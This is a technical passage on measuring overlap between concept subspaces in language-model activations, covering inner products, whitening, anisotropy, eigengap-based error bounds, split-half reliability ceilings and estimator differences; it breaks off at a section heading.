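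In language models, the direction that decides the next token is nearly at right angles to the directions of greatest variance. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) measured the angle between the main variance axes and the vector that the model uses to score its predicted token. Across ten instruction-tuned models, the angle averaged between 84° and 87°, depending on the prompts. These angles are weak evidence for Guda's suggestion that models keep the two apart to protect the prediction from interference, because in 4,096 dimensions a random direction averages about 89° from any single axis and 87° from a twelve-dimensional subspace. Still, the result shows that an index built on the top components would give almost no weight to a direction that directly determines the output.

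Guda also found that disrupting the low-variance remainder of the activations affected the text the models generated. This shows that a model can depend on activity outside its main components. The experiment does not identify which weak directions matter, because the remainder spans thousands of dimensions.

When comparing subspaces for a concept, using the covariance of the class averages as C solves part of the problem because it removes most of the variance unrelated to the concept. If k equals the rank of the class averages, the index is the fraction of the variance among those averages that remains after projection onto the other subspace.

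But a concept's own directions can also have unequal variance. The four-value concept in the first section had variances of 2 and 0.5 along its two axes. If another layer's subspace contained the first axis but not the second, the index would be 0.80, although projecting onto that subspace would make two of the four values identical. The projection overlap would be 0.50, so reporting both scores would show that a weak direction is missing. Whitening the activations gives every direction the same variance, which removes the weighting but also changes the angles.

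## How the inner product changes the angles

Whitening changes angles because an angle is not a property of two subspaces alone. It also depends on an inner product, the rule that combines two vectors into a number and so defines length and perpendicularity. The ordinary inner product is xᵀy. Any symmetric matrix M for which xᵀMx is positive for every nonzero x defines another one, xᵀMy, and the cosine becomes

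xᵀMy / √(xᵀMx · yᵀMy)

The cosines of the principal angles under M are the singular values of UᵀMV, where U and V are bases of the two subspaces that are orthonormal under M (UᵀMU = I and VᵀMV = I). For small angles, the sines are safer to use. *The Rotation of Eigenspaces of Perturbed Matrix Pairs* (Grubišić, Truhar and Veselić, 2010) gives them as the singular values of M^{½}(I − UUᵀM)V. Multiplying both sets of spanning vectors by M^{½} and running the ordinary computation gives the same angles. Knyazev's *subspacea* accepts M directly, either as a matrix or as a function that computes Mx.

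The vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a dot product of 8 and each has squared length 10, so their cosine is 0.8 and the angle between them is about 37°. If activations have standard deviations of 3 and 1 along the two axes, whitening divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, which gives (1, 1) and (1, −1). Their cosine is 0, so the angle is 90°. The matching M has 1/9 and 1 on its diagonal.

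Ranks, exactly shared directions and exact containment do not depend on M, so an angle of zero remains zero. Every other angle can change. If two subspaces meet only at the origin, one choice of M makes them orthogonal and another makes all their angles arbitrarily small.

How much an angle can change depends on M's condition number κ, here its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest. Two vectors that are orthogonal under one inner product can have a cosine of up to (κ − 1)/(κ + 1) under the other. In the example, κ is 9, so the bound is 0.8. *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) lists condition numbers from 2,600 to 284,000 for matrices built from the output vocabularies of 18 language models. Even at 2,600, a right angle can shrink to about 2°.

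### What training leaves open

A language model scores each possible next token y by the dot product λᵀγ(y). Here λ is the final activation and γ(y) is a vector for that token, stored in the unembedding matrix. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, consider replacing

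γ(y) with Aγ(y) + β, and λ with (A⁻¹)ᵀλ

for any invertible matrix A and any fixed vector β. The new score is λᵀγ(y) plus a term that is the same for every token, which the softmax cancels. The probabilities do not change, so the training objective, which depends only on them, cannot favour one version over another. But the angles between activations do change, unless A is a rotation combined with a uniform scaling.

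Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, describe the same freedom inside attention heads. A head's attention depends on dot products between query vectors and key vectors. Multiplying the queries by an invertible matrix and the keys by its inverse transpose leaves those products unchanged. Rotary position encoding, a common way of marking token order, restricts this freedom without removing it. KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding keys according to their cosine similarity, could therefore discard different tokens in two models that compute the same function. Yamagiwa and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing subspaces of the residual stream, which this change to the queries and keys does not affect.

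### Activation differences and probe weights

The paired transformation also affects comparisons between concept subspaces, because some methods build a subspace from activation differences and others from probe weights. If a change of coordinates replaces every activation h with Ah, a difference v between two activations becomes Av. A probe's weight vector w must become (A⁻¹)ᵀw, since only then does its output stay the same:

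((A⁻¹)ᵀw)ᵀ(Ah) = wᵀh

For a rotation, (A⁻¹)ᵀ equals A, so the two rules agree and the distinction is easy to miss. Under whitening, the rules have opposite effects, so weights grow along the directions where differences shrink.

Suppose two classes of activations are normally distributed along two uncorrelated axes, with standard deviations of 3 and 1 within each class, and their averages differ by (3, 1). The best linear probe then has weights proportional to (1/3, 1). The angle between the difference and the weights is 53°, although both describe the same concept and neither contains any noise. After whitening, the difference and the weights both become (1, 1), so the angle between them is zero. If we whitened the weights as though they were a difference, we would get (1/9, 1), which is 39° from (1, 1).

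An angle between a subspace of differences and a subspace of probe weights therefore compares two kinds of object, and a low overlap may result only from unequal variance. The comparison becomes valid if M is chosen for the differences and the weights are first multiplied by M⁻¹. Under whitening, M⁻¹ is the activation covariance C. Two sets of probe weights can be compared with each other, as Park, Pyun and Jo did for knowledge and prediction, but whitened angles between probe weights require C in place of C⁻¹. Yao and colleagues found published work that uses cosine to compare probe weights with steering vectors (activation differences that researchers add to change a model's behaviour) without stating which inner product the comparison relies on.

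### Anisotropy and three remedies

Activations are anisotropic when a few directions hold most of their variance. Researchers also use the word for activations that share a large common offset and so point roughly the same way. In *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026) sampled 2,000 vectors from each of seven models and averaged the cosine over all pairs. The average was 0.997 for GPT-2 and 0.821 for BERT, compared with 0.059 for word2vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector. A cosine of 0.99 between two GPT-2 vectors is therefore almost no evidence that their meanings are similar.

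Both forms of anisotropy inflate subspace overlap. If a researcher forgets to subtract the mean, two nine-dimensional subspaces can both contain the offset direction, which alone gives an overlap of about 0.11. Unequal variance raises the chance level, as we saw with the participation ratio, and can distort other scores too. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) constructs a two-dimensional example in which one dominant direction produces a high score for additive structure even though that structure is absent. Whitening lowers the score to 0.509.

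The simplest remedy is to centre the activations by subtracting their average over varied text from each one. This assumes that the offset carries no information about the concept. Centring does not change differences between activations, or subspaces built from class averages minus their common mean.

Another remedy is to centre the activations and then remove their top m principal components, replacing each activation h with h − EEᵀh, where the columns of E are those components. This assumes that the components do not carry the concept. If one of them does, removing it deletes a real match. Ono and colleagues note that m also has to be chosen for each model.

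Whitening keeps every direction but rescales it:

1. Centre the activations and compute their covariance matrix C.
2. Factor C as EΛEᵀ, with the eigenvectors in E and the eigenvalues on the diagonal of Λ.
3. Multiply each centred activation by EΛ^{−½}Eᵀ, which is C^{−½}.

After these steps, the ordinary angles equal the angles under M = C⁻¹. This version of whitening is called ZCA whitening. Rotating its output gives infinitely many other versions, but they all produce the same principal angles if the same matrix is applied to both subspaces. Whitening gives equal weight to a movement of one standard deviation in any direction. It also brings the chance level back to roughly the uniform one, so it corrects the same problem as a covariance-matched null. LEACE, a method for erasing concepts, uses whitening internally.

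Whitening is most sensitive to errors in the small eigenvalues, because it divides by their square roots. Suppose the true variance is the same in all 4,096 directions and we estimate C from 10,000 independent activations. Random matrix theory predicts that the estimated eigenvalues will range from about 0.13 to 2.7 times the true value, a twentyfold spread caused entirely by sampling noise. With 100,000 activations, the spread is still more than twofold. *Isotropy Matters* (2024) adds a constant ε to every eigenvalue before taking the inverse square root, which limits how much whitening stretches the directions with the least variance. Setting ε = 0 gives full whitening, and as ε becomes very large, the angles approach the ordinary ones.

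The vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1) show how much the choice matters:

| Treatment | Vectors afterwards | Principal angle |
|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1) and (3, −1) | 37° |
| Remove the dominant component | (0, 1) and (0, −1) | 0° |
| Whiten with ε = 9 | (0.71, 0.32) and (0.71, −0.32) | 48° |
| Whiten with ε = 1 | (0.95, 0.71) and (0.95, −0.71) | 73° |
| Whiten fully | (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 90° |

Ono and colleagues tested whether ZCA whitening, with a small ε, makes cosines agree better with human judgements of similarity. For GPT-2, the rank correlation on a standard set of word pairs rose from 0.263 to 0.620. For word2vec it fell from 0.686 to 0.661, and for a BERT model trained to spread its vectors out, the correlation on sentence pairs fell from 0.840 to 0.786. Whitening helped most where the anisotropy was extreme. But whitening also centred the vectors, and since the average cosine was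 0.997, centring could account for much of the gain. The researchers then repeated 70 cosine-based tests of social bias. After whitening, twelve results were no longer significant and ten others became significant, so anisotropy does not simply push every result upwards.

### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch choose M from the meaning of concepts instead of the variance of activations. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary independently of the other. Male–female and English–French are separable because every combination is possible (*king*, *queen*, *roi* and *reine*), but English–French and English–Russian are not. A causal inner product is one under which separable concepts are orthogonal.

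To find M without estimating thousands of concepts, Park, Choe and Veitch assume that if we draw a word at random from the vocabulary, its values for two separable concepts are uncorrelated. For example, knowing that the word is French should barely help us guess whether it refers to a woman. Let G be the covariance matrix of the token vectors γ(y), with every token weighted equally. The assumption narrows the choice of M to a family with one free positive number per dimension. They set all these numbers to 1, which gives M = G⁻¹, and say they have no principle for this choice.

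The matrix M = G⁻¹ applies to differences between token vectors. Activations transform the opposite way, so their matrix is G. Adding δ to the final activation changes the score of token y by δᵀγ(y). For two such changes, δ and δ′, δᵀGδ′ is the covariance between their effects on the scores across the vocabulary. Two directions in activation space are therefore orthogonal under G if their effects on the tokens' scores are uncorrelated.

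In Llama 2 7B, most pairs among 27 concepts were nearly orthogonal under this inner product, and the exceptions were mostly pairs of related concepts, such as different verb forms. The researchers also multiplied token directions by G⁻¹ to convert them to activation directions, then added the results to the final activation. Adding the male–female direction raised the score of *queen* relative to *king* but left *King* relative to *king* unchanged. This intervention supports the conversion rule more directly than the orthogonality does. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) offers weaker support. Judging by examples, features learned from the token vectors without whitening had no coherent meaning.

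*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2025) extended the framework to more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and represented categories as polytopes. The critique *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that the same orthogonality and polytopes appear practically everywhere, including where they should not. Unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions are already nearly orthogonal, and whitening can create further structure. In the extreme case, when a set has no more vectors than dimensions, whitening it by its own covariance generally places all the vectors at equal distances from each other. This would turn a ring of seven weekday averages into the corners of a regular simplex, whatever the model had learned. Orthogonality after whitening is therefore evidence about concepts only if suitable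 control concepts lack it.

Park, Choe and Veitch's argument is also limited for comparisons between layers, because it concerns the final activation, which the model multiplies directly by the token vectors. They leave intermediate layers to future work.

### Where concept directions lie

Acharya and colleagues tested whether the causal inner product helps transfer a concept direction from one language to another. They whitened each language's representations with a matrix built from its token vectors, rotated one language's representations onto the other's, and compared this with rotation alone. Across 68 combinations of model and language pair, whitening did better than rotation alone 50.3% of the time. Whitening with a fake matrix that had the same eigenvalues but random eigenvectors did better 51.0% of the time.

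They conclude that the specific directions add nothing beyond the spread of eigenvalues. But both versions improved the average cosine by only about 0.001, so there was almost no benefit to explain. The formula also multiplies concept vectors by the inverse square root of the matrix, which is the rule for token vectors. If the vectors were activation differences, the causal inner product would require the square root instead.

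The second finding is that concept directions in activation space lean towards directions along which token vectors vary little. For 27 concepts in 17 models, the researchers took the average difference between final-layer activations for paired words. They then ordered the eigenvectors of the token matrix from highest variance to lowest, and moved down the list until they had covered half of the difference vector's squared length. The eigenvectors up to that point accounted for 92.6% of the token variance on average, compared with 75.8% for random vectors. The gap was clear in 14 models, absent in two small Llama 3.2 models and reversed in OLMoE.

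Subtracting paired words could produce this pattern by cancelling whatever the words share, so Acharya and colleagues also used sparse autoencoder features and probe weights. They report the same tendency, using a score that is negative for low-variance directions. But random vectors also score below zero, because they spread evenly over thousands of directions and the variance is spread unevenly across them. Probes on Qwen 2.5 3B scored −0.185, barely different from the −0.175 for random vectors in that model.

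Differences between the token vectors themselves showed the opposite pattern. In the four models tested, concept pairs such as *king* and *queen* leaned towards high-variance directions, with scores of 0.046 to 0.103, while random pairs of tokens scored between −0.124 and −0.071. Acharya and colleagues suggest that the model rotates concepts from one region to the other as it processes text. The conversion rule in Park, Choe and Veitch gives a simpler explanation. Multiplying a token direction by G⁻¹ divides each component by the corresponding eigenvalue, which shifts weight towards the low-variance directions without any rotation during processing.

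These results are for the spectrum of the token vectors, and could differ for the covariance of the activations. Directions in which the token vectors vary little also carried information about grammar. Classifiers that predicted a word's part of speech from the activations did only slightly better with the top tenth of directions by token variance than with the bottom tenth (64.1% against 62.5% in Llama 3.1 8B), and in two Qwen 2.5 models the bottom tenth did better.

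### Problems with whitening concept subspaces

Each layer has its own covariance. If we whiten each subspace with its own layer's matrix, the two subspaces no longer share an inner product, and identical subspaces can appear to differ. Suppose both layers represent a concept along (1, 1), but the standard deviations are 3 and 1 at one layer and 1 and 3 at the other. Whitening turns the direction into (1/3, 1) at the first layer and (1, 1/3) at the second, which are 53° apart.

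Using one M for both layers prevents this. Grubišić and colleagues do something similar in a problem where the inner product itself changes, measuring every angle in the original one. For two layers, a reasonable M is the inverse of their average covariance. Activations tend to grow from layer to layer, so the later layer will dominate the average unless the researcher first scales the two covariances to the same total variance.

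Estimating a truncated subspace and then whitening it can also give a different result from whitening first, because whitening changes which directions are largest, and so generally changes which ones truncation keeps. The order doesn't matter if we keep the full span of a concept's class averages.

Whitening can also give weight to directions that the model barely uses. In *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy*, Ahnouch and Elaachak (2026) studied encoders that turn images and captions into vectors. In one version of CLIP, the 95 leading directions out of 768 held 66% of the average squared length before whitening and 12% afterwards, because whitening gives each direction an equal share. The remaining directions, which then held most of the squared length, were not pure noise, since they carried nearly all the signal that distinguished unfamiliar images from familiar ones.

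### The case for the ordinary inner product

The ordinary inner product is easier to justify from the residual stream than from the final scores. Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models divide each activation by its root-mean-square value, which is proportional to its ordinary length, before passing it to attention heads and MLPs. Stretching the stream unevenly would change these lengths by different factors for different activations, and no linear adjustment of the surrounding weights could undo that exactly. Rotations and uniform scaling can be undone, and they leave principal angles unchanged. The freedom that Park, Choe and Veitch describe applies after the last of these normalisations.

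Ordinary angles in the residual stream therefore do not depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. However, they do not necessarily measure what affects the model's computation, because the weights that read an activation respond far more strongly to some directions than to others.

One can also argue that training produces one particular set of weights, and that their geometry is a fact even if other weights would have done the same job. Yao and colleagues accept this, but reply that the fact applies only to that one trained network. To claim more, a researcher has to show that the angles are stable across random seeds and training runs.

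The ordinary inner product also has practical advantages. It requires no reference text or ε, and it stays the same across layers and papers. Whitening sometimes changes the results little. Toro-Hernández, Vieira Filho and Cabral-Carvalho (2026), in *Characterizing Human Semantic Navigation in Concept Production as Trajectories in Embedding Space*, used text embeddings to compare how patients and healthy people list a concept's properties, and found that whitening made only minor differences.

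For layers of one model, ordinary angles with a covariance-matched null are a sensible default, and whitened angles under a shared M are a useful check. If the overlap is well above its null with both, it does not depend on how we weight the directions. If it is high only before whitening, the shared part lies mostly in high-variance directions, which many unrelated concepts may also share. An overlap that appears only after whitening lies in low-variance directions and is worth confirming with a covariance matrix estimated from separate data.

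## How sampling noise moves an estimated subspace

Researchers estimate a concept subspace from a limited number of examples. A different set of sentences about the same concept would give slightly different activations, and therefore a different covariance matrix and a different subspace. If this sampling error is large, the measured overlap between two layers can be low even when the concept occupies the same subspace at both.

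### Why the eigengap matters

A tiny error in a covariance matrix can cause a large error in its eigenvectors. *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with variances of 1 + ε and 1 − ε along two axes. The leading eigenvector is (1, 0). If estimation error changes the matrix to [1 ε; ε 1], the leading eigenvector becomes (1, 1)/√2, which is 45° away, however small ε is. It moves this far because the difference between the two variances, 2ε, is also small.

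Davis and Kahan proved the general result in 1970. Let C be the true covariance matrix, with eigenvalues λ_1 ≥ λ_2 ≥ …, and let Ĉ be its estimate, with eigenvalues λ̂_1 ≥ λ̂_2 ≥ …. The columns of U are the top k eigenvectors of C, and those of Û are the top k eigenvectors of Ĉ. Then

‖sin Θ‖_F ≤ ‖Ĉ − C‖_F / δ

- Θ is the diagonal matrix of principal angles between the two subspaces, so ‖sin Θ‖_F is the chordal distance, (Σsin²θ_i)^½.
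- ‖Ĉ − C‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of the error.
- δ is λ_k − λ̂_{k+1}, the smallest true eigenvalue kept minus the largest estimated eigenvalue dropped. The theorem requires it to be positive.

A short calculation shows why the gap is in the denominator:

1. Take one of the k true eigenvectors, u_i, and one of the estimated eigenvectors outside the top k, û_j. Since Cu_i = λ_iu_i and Ĉû_j = λ̂_jû_j, we get û_jᵀ(Ĉ − C)u_i = (λ̂_j − λ_i)û_jᵀu_i.
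2. Dividing gives û_jᵀu_i = û_jᵀ(Ĉ − C)u_i / (λ̂_j − λ_i). The left side measures how much of a true concept direction has leaked into the discarded directions. The denominator has size at least δ.
3. Square both sides and add them up over all such pairs. The left side becomes Σsin²θ_i. The numerators are entries of the error matrix in rotated coordinates, so their squares add up to at most ‖Ĉ − C‖_F².

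Of the eigenvalue gaps, only the one between the last direction kept and the first one dropped affects how stable the subspace is. The plane of an evenly spaced weekday ring is therefore stable as long as the third eigenvalue is much smaller than the first two, even though noise can rotate the axes within the plane.

The gap δ is awkward to use because it mixes true and estimated eigenvalues. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, proved a bound that needs only the eigengap of the true matrix:

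‖sin Θ‖_F ≤ 2 min(√k ‖Ĉ − C‖_op, ‖Ĉ − C‖_F) / (λ_k − λ_{k+1})

The operator norm ‖Ĉ − C‖_op is the largest factor by which the error matrix stretches any vector. Suppose the four largest eigenvalues are 10, 8, 3 and 2.8, and the error has operator norm 0.5. Using the operator-norm term, the bound depends heavily on where we cut:

| Components kept | Eigengap | Bound on ‖sin Θ‖_F | Largest possible value |
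|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.28 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 8.66 | 1.73 |

With two components, the bound guarantees a projection overlap of at least 0.96 between the estimated and true subspaces. With three, it guarantees nothing, because it is at least √3, the largest value ‖sin Θ‖_F can take. An error of this size can swap the third and fourth components. But the three-dimensional subspaces contain the two-dimensional ones, whose overlap is at least 0.96, so the overlap at rank 3 must be at least 2 × 0.96/3, or 0.64.

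The simpler gap gives a looser bound. By Weyl's inequality, no eigenvalue moves by more than the operator norm of the error, so in this example λ̂_3 is at most 3.5 and δ is at least 4.5. The original theorem, with √k ‖Ĉ − C‖_op as the numerator, then gives a bound of 0.16 for two components instead of 0.28.

### Stacked activation differences

Many concept subspaces come from the singular value decomposition of a matrix M that is not symmetric, such as one with a row for each difference between two activations. Wedin extended the Davis–Kahan theorem to this case in 1972. Let σ_1 ≥ σ_2 ≥ … be the singular values of the noise-free matrix M, and let M̂ be the observed matrix. In the version that Chen and colleagues prove, if the error is smaller than the gap σ_k − σ_{k+1}, then

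sin θ_k ≤ ‖M̂ − M‖_op / (σ_k − σ_{k+1} − ‖M̂ − M‖_op)

where θ_k is the largest principal angle between the true and estimated subspaces. The bound covers both the right singular vectors, which are directions in activation space, and the left singular vectors, which are patterns across the rows.

The four class averages in the first section had singular values of 2.83, 1.41 and 0. If we add noise of operator norm 0.3 to that matrix, the estimated plane is at most 16° from the true one. Yu and colleagues also give a version for singular vectors that depends only on the true singular values and holds for noise of any size, but here its bound is too large to be informative.

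When a researcher keeps the full span of the class averages, the next true singular value is zero, so the gap equals the smallest singular value kept. The weakest direction of the concept therefore determines how reliable the whole subspace is.

### One component in high-dimensional noise

These theorems are worst-case bounds, so they hold for every error of a given size, including one that pushes the eigenvectors in the most damaging direction. Yu and colleagues show that such errors exist. If the top k eigenvalues are 3 and the rest are 1, an error with operator norm just above 1 can make the estimated subspace orthogonal to the true one, which is almost exactly what the bound allows. But sampling noise spreads over thousands of directions, and most of it has little effect on any one component.

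For language models, the bounds are often too loose to be useful. Suppose we have 1,000 activations in 4,096 dimensions, with noise of variance 1 in every direction and an extra variance of 5 along one direction. The eigengap is 5, but the covariance error has an operator norm of at least about 8, so the bound on the sine is above 3, even though a sine can't exceed 1. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) describes the guarantee as uninformative when the dimension is much larger than the number of samples.

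A sharper prediction is possible if we assume more about the noise. In the one-component model of *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis* (2009), each example is a random multiple of one fixed vector plus independent noise of equal variance in every direction. Let s be the variance of the signal divided by the variance of the noise in one direction, and let γ = d/n, where n is the number of examples. As d and n grow together, the squared cosine between the true component and its estimate approaches

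cos²θ = (1 − γ/s²) / (1 + γ/s)

if s is greater than √γ. Below that threshold it approaches zero, so the leading component of the data is unrelated to the real one. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) credits forms of this result to Johnstone and Lu, Nadler, and Paul.

To see where the denominator comes from, suppose we know each example's coefficient, as we do when labels are available. We could then estimate the direction by averaging, which leaves a signal of squared length s and noise of squared length γ, so the squared cosine would be s/(s + γ) = 1/(1 + γ/s). Principal component analysis (PCA) must also infer the coefficients, which multiplies the squared cosine by 1 − γ/s².

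With d = 4,096, n = 1,000 and s = 5, γ is 4.1 and the squared cosine is 0.46 (an angle of 47°). An estimate that used the correct labels would reach 0.55. The table shows how the PCA estimate improves with more data and how well two estimates from separate samples agree.

| Examples | Squared cosine with the true direction | Squared cosine between two independent estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 0 | About 0 |
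| 500 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| 10,000 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| 100,000 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The last column is the square of the middle one. Each estimate combines the true direction with a random direction orthogonal to it. In 4,096 dimensions the two random parts are almost orthogonal, so the cosine between the estimates is the product of their cosines with the true direction. Pacco and Ros (2023), in *Overlaps between eigenvectors of spiked, correlated random matrices*, derive the same product rule for a related model with independent noise.

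A large estimated variance does not show that the direction is accurate. With 1,000 examples, the estimated variance along the component would be about 10.9, although the true variance is 6. Noise alone would produce a leading component with a variance of about 9.1.

### How noise hides a shared subspace

If two layers represent a concept in exactly the same direction, and a researcher estimates that direction from a separate set of 1,000 examples at each layer, the overlap between the two estimates is only 0.21 in this model. A researcher who doesn't know how noisy the estimates are might conclude that most of the representation has changed.

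Noise can also create an apparent trend across layers. Suppose the direction never changes, but s is 5 in the early layers and 20 in the late ones. With a separate sample of 1,000 examples for each layer, the overlap would be 0.21 between two early layers and 0.67 between two late layers. The concept's direction would seem to become more stable with depth, even though only its strength had increased.

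When a subspace spans several directions, sampling noise can make two estimates of it look only partly shared. For example, a three-dimensional subspace might have components with s values of 20, 5 and 1.5, and be estimated twice from separate samples of 1,000 examples. The formula applies to each component separately when their variances differ clearly. The principal angles between the two estimates are then about 35° and 63° for the first two components, and about 90° for the third, which is below the threshold of 2.02. The overlap is 0.30. It would look as if the layers approximately shared one direction and had lost another, even though the true subspaces are identical.

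Noise in real activations is not equal in every direction. If it lies mostly in a few hundred directions, fewer dimensions contribute to the error, but the noise variance in those directions is larger, so the signal is harder to distinguish from it. The formula is therefore useful for judging whether noise could matter, but the reliability of an estimated subspace has to be measured from the data.

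### Measuring the reliability ceiling

The reliability ceiling is the overlap between two independent estimates of the same subspace. Neuroscientists use a similar idea when they test how well a model predicts brain recordings. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) defines the noise ceiling as an upper bound on the score any model can reach, given the noise in the recordings.

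For a comparison between layers A and B, a split-half estimate works as follows:

1. Divide the sentences at random into two halves, with the same number of examples of each concept value in both.
2. Estimate the subspace at each layer from each half, which gives A1, A2, B1 and B2, all with the same rank.
3. Compute the overlap of A1 with A2 and of B1 with B2. These are the ceilings for the two layers.
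4. Compute the overlap of A1 with B2 and of A2 with B1, and average the two. This is the comparison between the layers.
5. Repeat with many random splits and average the results.

Every comparison uses the same number of examples, and no sentence contributes to both sides of a comparison. A half-sized sample gives a lower ceiling than the full sample, so comparing full-data subspaces with a half-data ceiling would make the layers look more alike than they are.

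The usual way to adjust for sample size is the Spearman–Brown formula, which converts a correlation r between halves into 2r/(1 + r) for the full data. It is correct for the cosine between two average difference vectors under the simple noise model above, but not for principal components. With 500 examples in each half and s = 5, the cosine between the halves is 0.25. The formula predicts 0.41 for samples of 1,000, but the actual value is 0.46. Applied to the squared cosine, it gives 0.12 instead of 0.21. Comparing only subspaces estimated from half-size samples avoids the need for this adjustment.

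Maier and colleagues found that existing estimators underestimate the noise ceiling in various settings. One estimator, for example, treats real differences between trials as noise. The noise ceiling for subspace overlap can be too low for a similar reason. If one half of the data contains mostly news sentences and the other mostly dialogue, the two subspaces may differ because the model represents the concept differently in news and dialogue. The split should therefore be random within each type of text.

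The two samples must also be separate. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compares steering vectors from small sets of activation differences with a reference vector from 500. For most datasets, the cosine exceeded 0.9 with 100 differences and 0.95 with 150. But the small sets came from the same 500 differences as the reference, so even pure high-dimensional noise would have given a cosine of about √(150/500), or 0.55, at 150. Under the same simple noise model, a cosine of 0.95 with the reference implies a cosine of about 0.86 between vectors from two separate sets of 150, which would put the ceiling for the squared cosine at 0.74.

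When data are scarce, the bootstrap is an alternative to halving the sample. It draws n examples with replacement from the original n, so some appear several times and others not at all, and then estimates the subspace again. Repeating this shows how much the estimate varies. However, two bootstrap samples share many examples. If the difference vectors contain only noise, their averages in two bootstrap samples will have a cosine of about 0.5, compared with about 0 for independent samples. Bootstrap overlap therefore overestimates the ceiling when the signal is weak.

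### Reading an overlap against its ceiling and chance

An observed overlap is informative only if the ceiling is well above the chance level, which should come from a suitable null model.

| Ceiling | Observed overlap | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Near chance | Any value | The data cannot answer the question |
| High | Near chance | Good evidence that the subspaces differ |
| High | Near the ceiling | No difference that these data can detect |
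| Moderate | Between chance and the ceiling | Partial sharing, or directions that differ in reliability |

For single directions, we can correct for independent noise by dividing the observed squared cosine by the geometric mean of the two ceilings. If two layers have a squared cosine of 0.15 and both ceilings are 0.21, the corrected value is 0.71. The correction is only approximate for several directions, because noise usually affects the weak directions more. It is also unstable when the ceilings are low. In this example, the corrected value would be 0.94 if the true ceilings were 0.16, and 0.58 if they were 0.26.

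The same reasoning can show that a low score is real. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) measures how irrelevant text in a prompt changes a language model's accuracy on each question. The correlations between different models' changes were near zero. On the MMLU-Pro benchmark, split-half reliability after the Spearman–Brown correction was at least 0.75 for all eight models, so noise would have reduced a true correlation of 0.30 to no less than 0.22, still well above the observed values.

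A comparison with chance alone can be misleading. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* studies five categories of requests that models refuse, such as requests for copyrighted or deceptive material. For each category, it takes the differences between activations for matched prompts, removes two directions linked to the decision to refuse, and keeps the top two remaining components. A bootstrap shows how reliable these planes are:

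| Model | Same category, resampled data | Different categories |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.686 | 0.667 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.402 | 0.266 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.331 | 0.332 |

The researchers call the subspaces highly reproducible because the bootstrap overlaps are at least 700 times the value for random planes. But two planes have an overlap of 0.331 when both principal angles are 55°. The random baseline is also too low for a bootstrap, since every refitted plane lies in the span of the same examples. With 50 examples, random planes within that span would have an overlap of about 2/50, or 0.04, compared with about 0.0005 in the full space.

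In Llama and Mistral, the planes for different categories overlap about as much as the planes for a single category refitted to different bootstrap samples. This could mean that the true planes are almost identical, or that the refitted planes agree only in directions that all the categories share. The comparison is rough because the bootstrap used the eighth layer from the end, while the overlaps between categories are averages over the last twelve. The researchers also report that the leading eigenvalues are not well separated, and a small eigengap makes an estimated subspace unstable.

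### When noise raises the overlap

Errors that affect both estimates in the same way raise the overlap. If a researcher uses the same 1,000 sentences to estimate a direction at two neighbouring layers, the estimates share most of their sampling error, so they could be almost identical even if both were 47° from the true direction. In Pacco and Ros's model, the overlap reaches 1 when the signal and the noise are the same in both matrices. *On the overlaps between eigenvectors of correlated random matrices* (2016) covers the intermediate case, where two samples share some of their data.

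Errors in two subspace estimates can be correlated even when the estimates use different examples. Ackerman and colleagues checked their subspaces on a second group of 377 people, but 326 of them were close relatives of someone in the first group. Genetic features peculiar to the first group could therefore reappear in the second, so agreement between the groups may overstate how well the subspaces would replicate in unrelated people.

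Uneven noise causes a different problem, which more data does not solve. Suppose a concept has variance 5 along one axis, while the noise has variance 8 along a second axis and 1 everywhere else. The total variance is 6 along the first axis and 8 along the second, so PCA returns the second. Two large samples would agree almost perfectly on this direction, even though it is unrelated to the concept. The reliability ceiling would be close to 1 because it measures only whether an estimate is repeatable.

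*Subspace Recovery from Heterogeneous Data with Non-isotropic Noise* (Duchi, Feldman and colleagues, 2022) removes this bias when each source of data provides at least two samples. The method multiplies each sample by another from the same source, rather than by itself as a covariance matrix does. If the noise in the two samples is independent and averages to zero, it cancels in expectation whatever its shape, leaving only the signal. The paper proves that the estimator's error is within a constant factor of the best possible in general settings.

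To estimate the weekday subspace, a researcher could average the activations for each day over two separate sets of sentences and subtract each set's overall mean. The researcher would then take the outer product of each day's average from one set with its average from the other, sum these over the days, and symmetrise the result. The leading eigenvectors of this matrix span the estimated subspace. This method removes noise that differs between the sets. If the Monday sentences in both sets mention work more often than the sentences for other days, that difference remains in the estimate, and only a better choice of sentences can remove it.

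## How the estimation method changes the subspace

An estimator is the procedure that turns activations and labels into a concept subspace. Two estimators can return different subspaces from the same activations, even with unlimited data, because each optimises a different quantity. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) studied truthfulness and sentiment in three language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Directions fitted to detect a concept had a cosine of 0.25 to 0.46 with the difference between the class averages. A researcher who used a detector at layer 10 and a difference of averages at layer 20 would therefore find an overlap between 0.06 and 0.21 even if the representation had not changed.

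### Averages and differences

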